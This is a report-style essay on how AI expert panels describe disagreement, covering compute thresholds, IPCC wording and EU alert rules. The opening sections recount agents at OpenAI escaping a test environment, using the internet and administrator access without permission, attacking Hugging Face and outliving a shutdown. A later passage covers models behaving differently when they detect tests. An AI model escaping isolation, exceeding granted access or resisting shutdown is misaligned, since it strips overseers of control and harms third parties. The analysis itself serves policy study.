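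Critics mostly blamed the environment that allowed the attack. Four security specialists blamed human error or failed isolation, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Martin Boone said he would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. The agents escaped OpenAI's environment through a previously unknown flaw in its system for installing software from outside. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked whether a person or an AI had set up the environment.

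Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use OpenAI's own disclosures to argue that people could have stopped the agents much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff advised that the evaluation could go on |
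| 5 to 7 July | Another alert revealed that agents had administrator-level access to an internal tool; the company partly fixed the problem and resumed the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 to 25 July | It shut down the research models, then stopped training and inference |
| 29 July | It found one last version still running |

Nguyen and her co-authors conclude that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. In their account, the monitoring worked and the staff decided to continue. They warn that an investigation that starts from the models' behaviour could give the company a defence.

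The critics' evidence is strong on what OpenAI did wrong but weaker on whether humans had control. Under the panel's definition, control depends on whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A company that repeatedly overrides its own alarms doesn't seem able to do that, even if a working off switch exists. The critics can fairly answer that this makes loss of control a failure of management, which governments already know how to punish. The panel doesn't deny this, and in its press release it calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the breach. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, wants assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

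Experts disagree partly over what "loss of control" means. Researchers use the term for anything from the sudden escape of a superintelligent system to a very gradual disempowerment of humanity, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades cases on separate scales for severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The Hugging Face breach would score low on severity. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real-world case of loss of control, but that its immediate consequences were limited. Its persistence is harder to grade, because OpenAI hardly tried to interrupt the agents until late July. A panel that used both scales could agree on much of this without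 agreeing on whether to call the breach a loss of control.

METR's investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that their review was brief and addressed specific questions about the models' behaviour, not root causes. The public evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did than on why OpenAI failed to stop them. This imbalance may have encouraged people to talk about the agents.

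Two kinds of evidence could change the positions of the two sides. A full investigation with access to OpenAI's internal messages would show whether anyone gave an order that the agents then got around. Testers could also examine the role of safeguards. Marcus notes that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that a public version would have, and he considers the breach a kind of upper bound. Testers could run the same models with their normal safeguards in a properly isolated copy of the environment. If the attempts to escape stopped, that would strongly support his view, and if they continued, it would strongly support the panel's. The copy would have to be realistic enough that the agents did not recognize it as a test, since evaluation awareness could change their behavior.

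### From this incident to more capable agents

The panel uses the incident to explain how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious harm if agents become more capable. It doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Both refusals are sound. Nobody can calculate from one incident how often a much more capable system would escape. OpenAI eventually stopped these agents, but that is little evidence that it could stop agents that are better at hiding what they do. A sceptic could raise the same objections to almost any new technology, though, since no experiment today can prove that a future machine will be safe. The panel could answer this by stating in advance what evidence would reassure it, such as several years in which more capable agents made fewer attempts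 to get around their restrictions.

The panel's July report had used similar wording. According to the news outlet Rudaw, it found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either, and a minister can't tell from the missing guarantee whether the chance of a violation is one in ten or one in a million. Readers can easily mistake the finding for a forecast.

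The press release for the September brief also makes stronger claims than the panel's summary of the brief. The summary says that stopping the agents doesn't show humans will keep control of more capable ones. The press release says that stopping this incident is no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents "today", and adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Common Dreams put that last claim in its headline. An official who wants to quote the panel should use the summary or the brief itself.

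On the day the panel released the brief, several of its members criticised the way some people in the industry talk about AI risk. A journalist had asked about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity before 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should separate what they know from what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or doesn't matter. Bengio said that anyone who shouts very loudly should expect somebody else to shout back. He also distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations.

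These members disagreed mainly with people outside the panel, but their emphasis differed. Barral spoke about the harm that fear does, while Bengio also wanted a global discussion of how severe the risks are. Barral's employer, DeepMind, may benefit from calmer language, although its own chair was talking about "early warning shots" a few weeks later. None of the three disputed the brief's account of the incident. They had reason to worry about tone, because a minister who has heard that everyone will be dead by 2030 may find a report about credentials and network isolation trivial.

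Experts who are sceptical about what an incident means can support the same policy as those who are alarmed by it. Marcus saw no sign in the agents' behaviour that they had formed a goal of their own, but he still called the breach a wake-up call and proposed slowing down or pausing. Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to hold the company responsible. The Singapore Consensus had stated in July that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. Panel members could agree with that statement whether or not they accept the term "loss of control".

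### How fast AI is improving

The UN panel's best-known figure on the speed of progress is METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported this as a doubling of "task complexity", which is different because a long task, such as copying 10,000 addresses by hand, can be simple.

The panel says the trend could allow AI to complete work that takes people days or weeks. Going from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to tasks of one working month (about 160 hours) is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings. That would take about 17 months at four months per doubling, and about 30 at seven. Experts who accept the same measurement can therefore disagree by more than a year about when to expect a given ability, even if they assume the trend will continue.

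Sceptics also point out that METR's measure requires success only half the time. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to convert it to other success rates. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, then its chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). If *h* is 8 hours, the agent would manage 80% success only on tasks of up to about 2.6 hours. The limit for 99% success, which would matter much more to a bank that wants to automate its payments, would be about 7 minutes.

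That argument works less well for attacks. An attacker who fails can usually try again, and needs to succeed only once. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also shared their discoveries, so later attempts could build on earlier ones. A panel should therefore use a high success rate when writing about jobs and a much lower one when writing about cyberattacks.

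The Singapore Consensus has other evidence of rapid progress. According to its contributors, new AI abilities have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. AI models have also surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. But the number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how hard people look, and a model that answers questions about a virus better than a biologist may be of little help to someone who can't do the laboratory work. A third finding probably matters more to governments. On common benchmarks, models that anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, officials have at most about a year between seeing a dangerous ability in a company's model and finding it in a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw.

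It is harder to say whether AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Le Poidevin, the UN panel foresees self-improving AI emerging over time. The Singapore contributors report that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, but this describes how companies divide up the work and doesn't show how much faster it now goes.

Making programming much faster may speed up AI research as a whole by much less. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on programming, and AI makes the programming ten times as fast. The project now takes 55 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed. People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that AI will also learn to choose experiments and interpret the results. Sceptics answer that researchers would still have to wait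 for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

Companies' impressions of their own speed are poor evidence. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but programmers' ability to judge their own speed has probably not improved as much.

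A steady trend doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research either. If progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, a constant doubling time might already depend on help from AI. Companies are also spending more on chips each year, which could keep the trend steady even if AI isn't helping. The best evidence would be a randomised trial inside a frontier company, in which some research teams had the newest models and others had last year's. An outside body would have to check the results. Without such a trial, clearly faster progress while spending on chips and staff stayed flat could persuade sceptics.

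### Whether training compute indicates danger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring it under the rules on systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, such as multiplications) to train it. The developer can still argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold that does.

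Engineers estimate the compute used to train a model as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to produce a prediction and about four to correct it.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
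|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1 is well above the compute threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is at about a third of it. But DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most of the benchmarks it chose when it released its model in December 2024, five months after Meta's. DeepSeek used less than a tenth as much compute as Meta, partly because only a small part of its model is active for each token.

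Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, generalised the objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The EU's legislators expected some of this, and wrote in the Act's preamble that the threshold should change with the technology and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks. The choice of number is also partly a convention, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

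The Hugging Face breach suggests another problem, which is that training compute hardly reflects how developers configure and run their models. OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse cybersecurity tasks, according to Common Dreams, and it ran about 1,200 agents in an environment with weak isolation. The training compute would have been almost the same if the models had kept their normal refusals, or if OpenAI had run a single copy on an isolated computer.

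Supporters of the compute threshold reasonably reply that a regulator needs some way to choose which of thousands of models to examine, and that a developer knows its training compute before the model exists. Benchmark scores come later, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on them. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold spares most small companies. On this view, the AI Office should use the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only to decide which models to examine first, and should use other evidence to judge how dangerous they are.

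This defence is persuasive as long as officials don't treat a model below the threshold as safe. To check how often that would be a mistake, researchers could run the same tests of dangerous abilities on a large sample of models on both sides of the threshold. They could then count the dangerous models below it and the harmless ones above it. Critics would have less reason to object if hardly any models below the threshold were dangerous, but if many were, the AI Office would need to rely more on tests and on how many people use a model. Researchers would have to repeat the study regularly, because a result from 2026 might not hold in 2028.

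### Facts, extrapolation and acceptable risk

In each of these disputes, experts disagree about the facts, about the future, and about how much risk to accept. Bengio's distinction between what scientists know and what they extrapolate covers the first two. How much risk to accept depends on values, and technical experts have no special authority on that question.

| Dispute | Fact | Extrapolation | Acceptable risk |
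|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | How often models behave differently when they recognise a test | Whether tests will keep up with more capable models | How much doubt a regulator should tolerate before a model's release |
| Hugging Face breach | Whether the agents would have attacked with normal safeguards on | Whether more capable agents would defeat better safeguards | Which experiments a company may run at all |
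| Speed of progress | How much AI shortens research projects today | Whether the doubling continues | How far ahead of the evidence a government should legislate |
| Training compute | How many dangerous models are below 10^25 operations | Whether compute will go on tracking ability | How many harmless models to regulate in order to catch a dangerous one |

More testing can settle only the disagreements about facts. If OpenAI gave testers access, they could find out within months whether its agents would still have attacked with their safeguards on. No test of today's agents can show what agents will do in 2030, but a panel can ask both sides to predict next year's results and then compare the predictions with what happens. This is slow, though the panel will be able to check some of the predictions while it is still in office.

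Testing can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose researchers established that 2% of the models below the EU's threshold are dangerous. One minister might want to lower the threshold as a result, while another might think the risk too small to justify the paperwork for the other 98%. Neither would be misunderstanding the science, and a panel that kept asking for more research would only delay their decision.

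A chair can find out what kind of disagreement two members have by asking each what would change their mind. If they name the same experiment, the panel should recommend running it or look for someone who already has. If they agree on every likely result and still want different policies, the chair should tell the politicians plainly that the choice is theirs.

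## Writing down agreement and disagreement

Once a chair knows what the members disagree about, somebody has to describe the disagreement in a text that a minister can use. Members agree most easily on vague sentences. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his board agreed to write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". An official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence. One had been thinking of 20 to 80 and another of 80 to 20.

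Advisory bodies differ in how they turn a divided discussion into a text. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line. In the International AI Safety Report, a chair and independent writers decide the final text. The UN's AI panel asks its members only for broad agreement.

### Line-by-line approval in the IPCC

The IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, as Oweke points out for the Council on Foreign Relations. A report goes through these steps:

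1. Governments agree on an outline that experts have drafted.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses among them.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version.
5. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers.
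6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

In the approval session, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence and propose changes. The authors tell them whether the new wording still fits the underlying chapters. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group negotiates the passage. Governments accept the full report as a whole, so they negotiate only the summary's wording in detail. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with over 78,000 review comments before the governments spent two weeks on the summary.

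The main benefit is that governments find it hard to disown what they have approved. In 2021 they approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. A minister from an oil-producing country can't easily dismiss that as activists' opinion, because his own delegation agreed to it.

The drawback is that a government can get rid of a sentence it finds awkward. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the 2014 report's chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates would approve his section of the summary only after removing almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. The full chapter remained available, but few ministers read the chapters. The IPCC's rules allow a government to have a differing view recorded if consensus fails, but deleting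 the disputed sentence is usually quicker.

An AI panel would struggle to copy this procedure. The UN panel had about three months between its first meeting and its report. A plenary would also have given the United States, which objects to the panel's existence, a say over every line. Oweke writes that even the IPCC's approvals have become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

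AI panels could more easily borrow the IPCC's calibrated language, which gives certain words a fixed meaning. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. These are the main terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
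| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

IPCC authors must also judge how solid a finding is. They grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use the finding's position on the resulting grid to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and authors have some discretion between the extremes. They normally use the probability terms only when their confidence is high.

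The grid is useful because it distinguishes two situations that might both be described as "the science is uncertain." If the evidence is limited but agreement is high, a few studies point the same way and a government could pay for more. If the evidence is robust but agreement is low, experts interpret the many existing studies differently. Another study of the same kind would probably not help, and somebody needs to find out why the existing ones conflict.

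Fixed terms can still mislead a reader who combines them. The International AI Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and its environment gives it the opportunity. Suppose a panel wrote that each condition was "likely". If the conditions were independent and each had a probability of 66%, the chance of all three would be about 29%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. A panel that uses this vocabulary should therefore rate the likelihood of the conclusion as well as of each condition.

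### A chair with the final say

The International AI Safety Report has no approval session. The governments at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared account of the science before they negotiated about policy, and Britain commissioned independent experts to write it. A team of over 30 people wrote the second edition, led by Yoshua Bengio as chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. It covers evidence published before December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

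Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. Bengio's team then sent a combined draft to three groups: an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Governments could nominate researchers as well as officials to the panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

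This procedure suits a divided field because nobody outside the writing team can delete an account of a dispute. In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues say that experts disagree about how likely and severe it might be. They cite six works whose authors find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and four whose authors do not. They also give the sceptics' arguments that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can look up both sides, though the number of citations doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

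Bengio and colleagues' passage on jobs is better still, because it explains why economists disagree. Some expect modest effects, and others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses humans at nearly all tasks. According to the passage, this disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether AI will ever do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour ministry can follow evidence on both questions, which is much more useful to it than being told only that economists disagree.

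The obvious worry about this model is the chair's influence. Bengio has strong public views on loss of control, and another chair might have given the subject less room. The choice of advisers offers some protection, since they included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that people should think of AI as a normal technology. But readers can't see what either of them objected to. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, whereas the Safety Report lists only its reviewers' names.

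The text also doesn't commit anyone to its findings. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. A minister can praise the report at a summit and reject its findings a week later without contradicting herself. This is a drawback of keeping governments away from the wording, but it's probably worth accepting in a field where the evidence could be out of date before a line-by-line negotiation ended.

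### What "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" conceals

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says at the front of its July report that the text is a broad consensus. It adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, and that members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

This formula helped 40 people finish a report after one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. But it applies to the whole text, so a reader can't tell whether 39 members support a particular finding or only 25. A government that dislikes a finding can suggest that members disputed it, and the members who support the finding have no published count to prove otherwise.

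Readers also can't tell whether members agreed because they had studied the evidence or because they trusted the colleagues who wrote the text. The panel includes specialists in robotics, language technology and children's use of the internet, who may accept a paragraph on loss of control for either reason. Both reasons are reasonable, but only the first adds independent support. The panel could have shown the difference by reporting the views of the relevant working group separately.

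No member used the right to have a disagreement stated at the end of the text. This is some evidence that no member strongly opposed the report. It's weaker evidence that every member agreed with each sentence, because a member with a moderate doubt about one paragraph might not want to appear as the only dissenter in the panel's first publication.

Officials can make the findings sound firmer than the disclaimer allows. The United Nations reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, its technology envoy, said the report's findings on unequal benefits from AI were now "independently verified". But the panel reviewed existing research and didn't repeat any of the studies. Gill also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so readers might easily mistake his description for the panel's.

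The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can describe disagreement well, as it does on AI's contribution to productivity. It writes that forecasts differ by a factor of about ten and gives figures from both ends. It also reports that forecasters disagree mostly about how the economy will absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI will advance. A finance ministry can get a fair picture of the dispute from those few lines.

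### One dispute in three reports

The panel handled loss of control quite differently. Three texts from 2026 deal with the same risk:

- In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities to pose it, that its likelihood is uncertain, and that experts disagree.
- In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain more agency, and that current oversight can't manage this adequately. Its passages on the subject don't mention a disagreement about likelihood.
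- Also in July, the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called AI behaviour that undermines control an early warning of such scenarios, and listed the research they wanted on it.

Bengio's February report and the UN panel's report five months later define loss of control differently. The February report counts only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it treats misbehavior by today's systems as a reliability problem. The UN report refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could include an agent that an engineer shuts down the next morning. Both reports could therefore be right about the systems of early 2026. Agents did improve between the two reports, but a minister who read both might overestimate how much more worried the experts had become.

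"Grows significantly" also doesn't specify a starting level. A rise in risk from 10% to 20% should worry a government far more than a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%, even though the first is a doubling and the second is a tenfold increase. The panel lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, from productivity to the environment, but leaves out loss of control. An official could easily infer that the science on loss of control is more settled than the science on jobs.

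The IPCC's grid would have helped here. With invented grades, the panel might have written:

- AI agents sometimes violate their instructions (robust evidence, high agreement).
- Current oversight would miss some of these violations (medium evidence, high agreement).
- More capable agents will escape control in a way that nobody can reverse (limited evidence, low agreement).

The members might have chosen other grades, but a reader would still see that the main dispute is about the last statement, and that a government could act on the others without waiting for that dispute to end.

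### How readers understand probability words

Defined words help only if readers know the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 reports that contained terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the sentences, others could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each term.

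The volunteers tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Even people who had the table in front of them often departed from it. If an official reads "very likely" as 70%, she will think there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the IPCC meant at most 10%.

Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) then studied a sample of American adults in *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports*. People's readings of the terms varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Adding numbers to the words brought their answers closer to the official definitions, whatever their politics. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. They found the same pull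 towards 50% and the same benefit from adding numbers.

Readers understand probability words much better when the numbers appear beside them. In *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing Than Numbers*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how people interpreted the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. They divided 924 participants among four formats. With no definitions, 32% of answers matched the official meaning, compared with 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets in the sentence. Putting the definitions behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

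These participants weren't ministers or their advisers, and officials who read such reports every week may do better. But politicians often meet a finding in a newspaper or a two-page briefing, without the table that defines its terms. A panel that means at least 90% should therefore write "very likely (at least 90%)" every time. Drafters may find this ugly, and some experts dislike it because a number looks more precise than their knowledge is. A range largely answers that objection because it shows the imprecision.

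The experiments also suggest caution about undefined words. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members with very different odds in mind could all sign that sentence, as Kent's colleagues did with their own estimate in 1951.

### The ice that the headline range left out

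When experts can't agree on any number for a risk, the risk can disappear from the most widely quoted figure. This happened in the IPCC's 2007 report with the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by several metres. In 2001, IPCC experts had agreed that the sheet was very unlikely to cause a substantial rise in the 21st century.

New observations undermined that agreement. In 2002 a large ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Satellites showed that glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica were also flowing faster. Computer models couldn't reproduce the faster flow, so the authors had no accepted way to project it, and they disagreed about how much it might add to sea level.

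They decided to publish a range for the processes they could model, which was 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s. It excluded any future rapid changes in ice flow. The summary warned that the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that they could not rule out larger values. But the 2001 report had given an upper end of 88 centimetres, and a reader who compared the two ranges could still conclude that the danger had shrunk. The ranges used different methods and dates, and scientists had become less sure of the danger's limits.

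For *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the IPCC's attempt to settle on a projection. They found that new evidence only partly explained the difficulty. The way the IPCC had selected authors and organised them into writing groups also contributed. Oppenheimer was not a neutral observer, since he had been an IPCC author and had already criticised the result in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). He and his co-authors argued there that policymakers need to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out.

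The 2007 report had no good basis for putting a number on the contribution that scientists understood least, and an invented number could have done more harm than leaving it out. But the report made the mistake of letting an incomplete range become the headline. An engineer who built a sea wall for 59 centimetres would have made no allowance for the missing contribution.

The IPCC later found a better way to write this. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise that reached about 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and labelled that statement low confidence. Because the summary now included a number for the more doubtful outcome, a city could plan for 1 metre and keep the option of building higher.

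An AI panel could repeat the original mistake with any risk that lacks good measurements. Irreversible loss of control is one such risk, because it has had no victims so far for researchers to count, as they can with fraud and deepfakes. If the headline includes only what the members can measure, leaving out the other risks will look like reassurance.

### Minority statements, ranges and named dissents

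A minority statement lets the majority state its finding clearly while the dissenters explain in a paragraph why they reject it. The drawback is false balance, since two dissenters out of 40 may get half the press coverage, and a company that dislikes the finding will quote them for years. The panel can limit this by printing the number of members on each side next to the statement and requiring the minority to cite evidence, as the majority must. Members may also threaten to write a dissent to get the main text weakened, but a chair who is willing to print the dissent can ignore the threat.

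A range is less confrontational, since nobody has to be the dissenter, and it preserves the views at the edges, which an average would hide. But people tend to use whichever end suits them. If a panel reported that its members put a risk between 0.1% and 25%, a company would cite the lower figure and a campaign group the higher one. Readers can also misunderstand what a range covers. The IPCC's "likely" range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside it, but many readers probably take its upper end for a maximum. A panel should state whether its range is the full spread of opinion or a narrower band, and explain what the people at each end believe.

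Readers learn the most from dissents that name the dissenter. In 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published estimates of how many cancers low doses of radiation cause. Its chair, Edward Radford, added a statement arguing that the committee's preferred estimate was too low, and another member, Harald Rossi, added one arguing that it was too high. Readers learned that the committee had settled on a compromise, and they could look up the work of both men. But the process was slow, and the academy had halted an earlier version of the report the year before because of the same dispute.

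Naming dissenters also lets readers check for conflicts of interest, which would matter if an employee of an AI company objected to a finding about that company. But a researcher whose government nominated her, or whose employer builds frontier models, has more to lose by signing an objection and may keep quiet, even though her doubts may be the ones a minister most needs to hear.

Recording agreement and disagreement in detail isn't worth the trouble for most findings. A panel could choose the ten or so sentences governments are most likely to act on, have every member grade each one privately, and publish the counts. Members could add a short statement explaining their grades, with or without their name. This would take 40 people an afternoon and would fix most of the problems with the UN panel's formula.

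### Agreeing on what to research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mainly sets out what researchers should study, which made consensus easier because contributors didn't need to agree on how large each risk is. Two people who put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and 25% can both want safety tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

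The writers began with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending the meeting in May, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as people from campaign groups that want much stricter controls on AI. It would have been hard to get all of them to contribute to a text on AI policy, and the organisers left policy research out of scope.

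Rivals had another reason to agree. The contributors point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. They think the same is true of some AI research, such as work on methods for assessing risks or verifying that a company has kept a promise. A company gives away little by sharing these methods, and it benefits if its competitors avoid a disaster.

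This kind of agreement is easy to reach, though, because the list can always get longer and nobody has to drop a favourite topic. The Singapore Consensus groups its priorities into seven policy areas, ranging from screening orders for synthetic DNA to watermarking images and making AI agents traceable. A ministry with money for two projects would struggle to choose among them. The organisers could have forced a ranking by giving each contributor an imaginary budget of $100 million to divide among the priorities. The totals would have shown funders what the group valued most and exposed the disagreements about risk that the list conceals.

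The document also includes some claims about the size of the risks. Its contributors write that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years". They also report that scientists broadly expect advanced hacking abilities to spread and cause disruption within months. A researcher could support every item on the agenda and still doubt these forecasts. The description of the process doesn't explain what counted as "broad consensus" or how a contributor could object to a sentence. An official should therefore treat the agreement on research as stronger than the agreement on the forecasts.

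A research agenda can also postpone a dispute that a government will have to face later. One of the priorities is to define clear "red lines" for abilities that would let an AI system undermine human control. Companies and their critics could both support that research, but they may well disagree again when someone proposes where to draw the lines.

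## How the European Union's Scientific Panel feeds into enforcement

The EU's Scientific Panel can start a legal procedure, whereas most advisory bodies on AI finish their work when they publish a text. If a majority of the panel's 60 members suspect that a general-purpose AI model is dangerous, they can send the AI Office a qualified alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers against the company behind the model. By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had sent an alert. It had influenced enforcement less formally, by suggesting questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

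### What can trigger a qualified alert

The panel's purpose is to support enforcement of the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk.

The first ground covers a danger that the experts can link to a particular model, such as a chatbot on sale in the EU that gives working instructions for attacking hospital networks. A general worry that AI agents are getting harder to control wouldn't be enough. But "reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, which seems right because panel members usually can't test a model thoroughly until the AI Office has obtained access to it.

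The second ground is useful when a model has escaped the stricter rules. After an alert, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. The company then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The panel's sixty researchers follow the field and may well notice such a model before officials do, particularly if it comes from a small company.

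The alert can be short. It must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify a contact point at the company. The panel can add information it gathered itself, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone has come to harm or recommend what the AI Office should do.

### Thirty-one votes

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an alert needs "at least a simple majority of the members". With 60 members, that most naturally means 31 votes, however many members take part. If only 45 vote, the alert needs 69% support, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The Commission justifies the requirement by citing the consequences an alert can have for a company.

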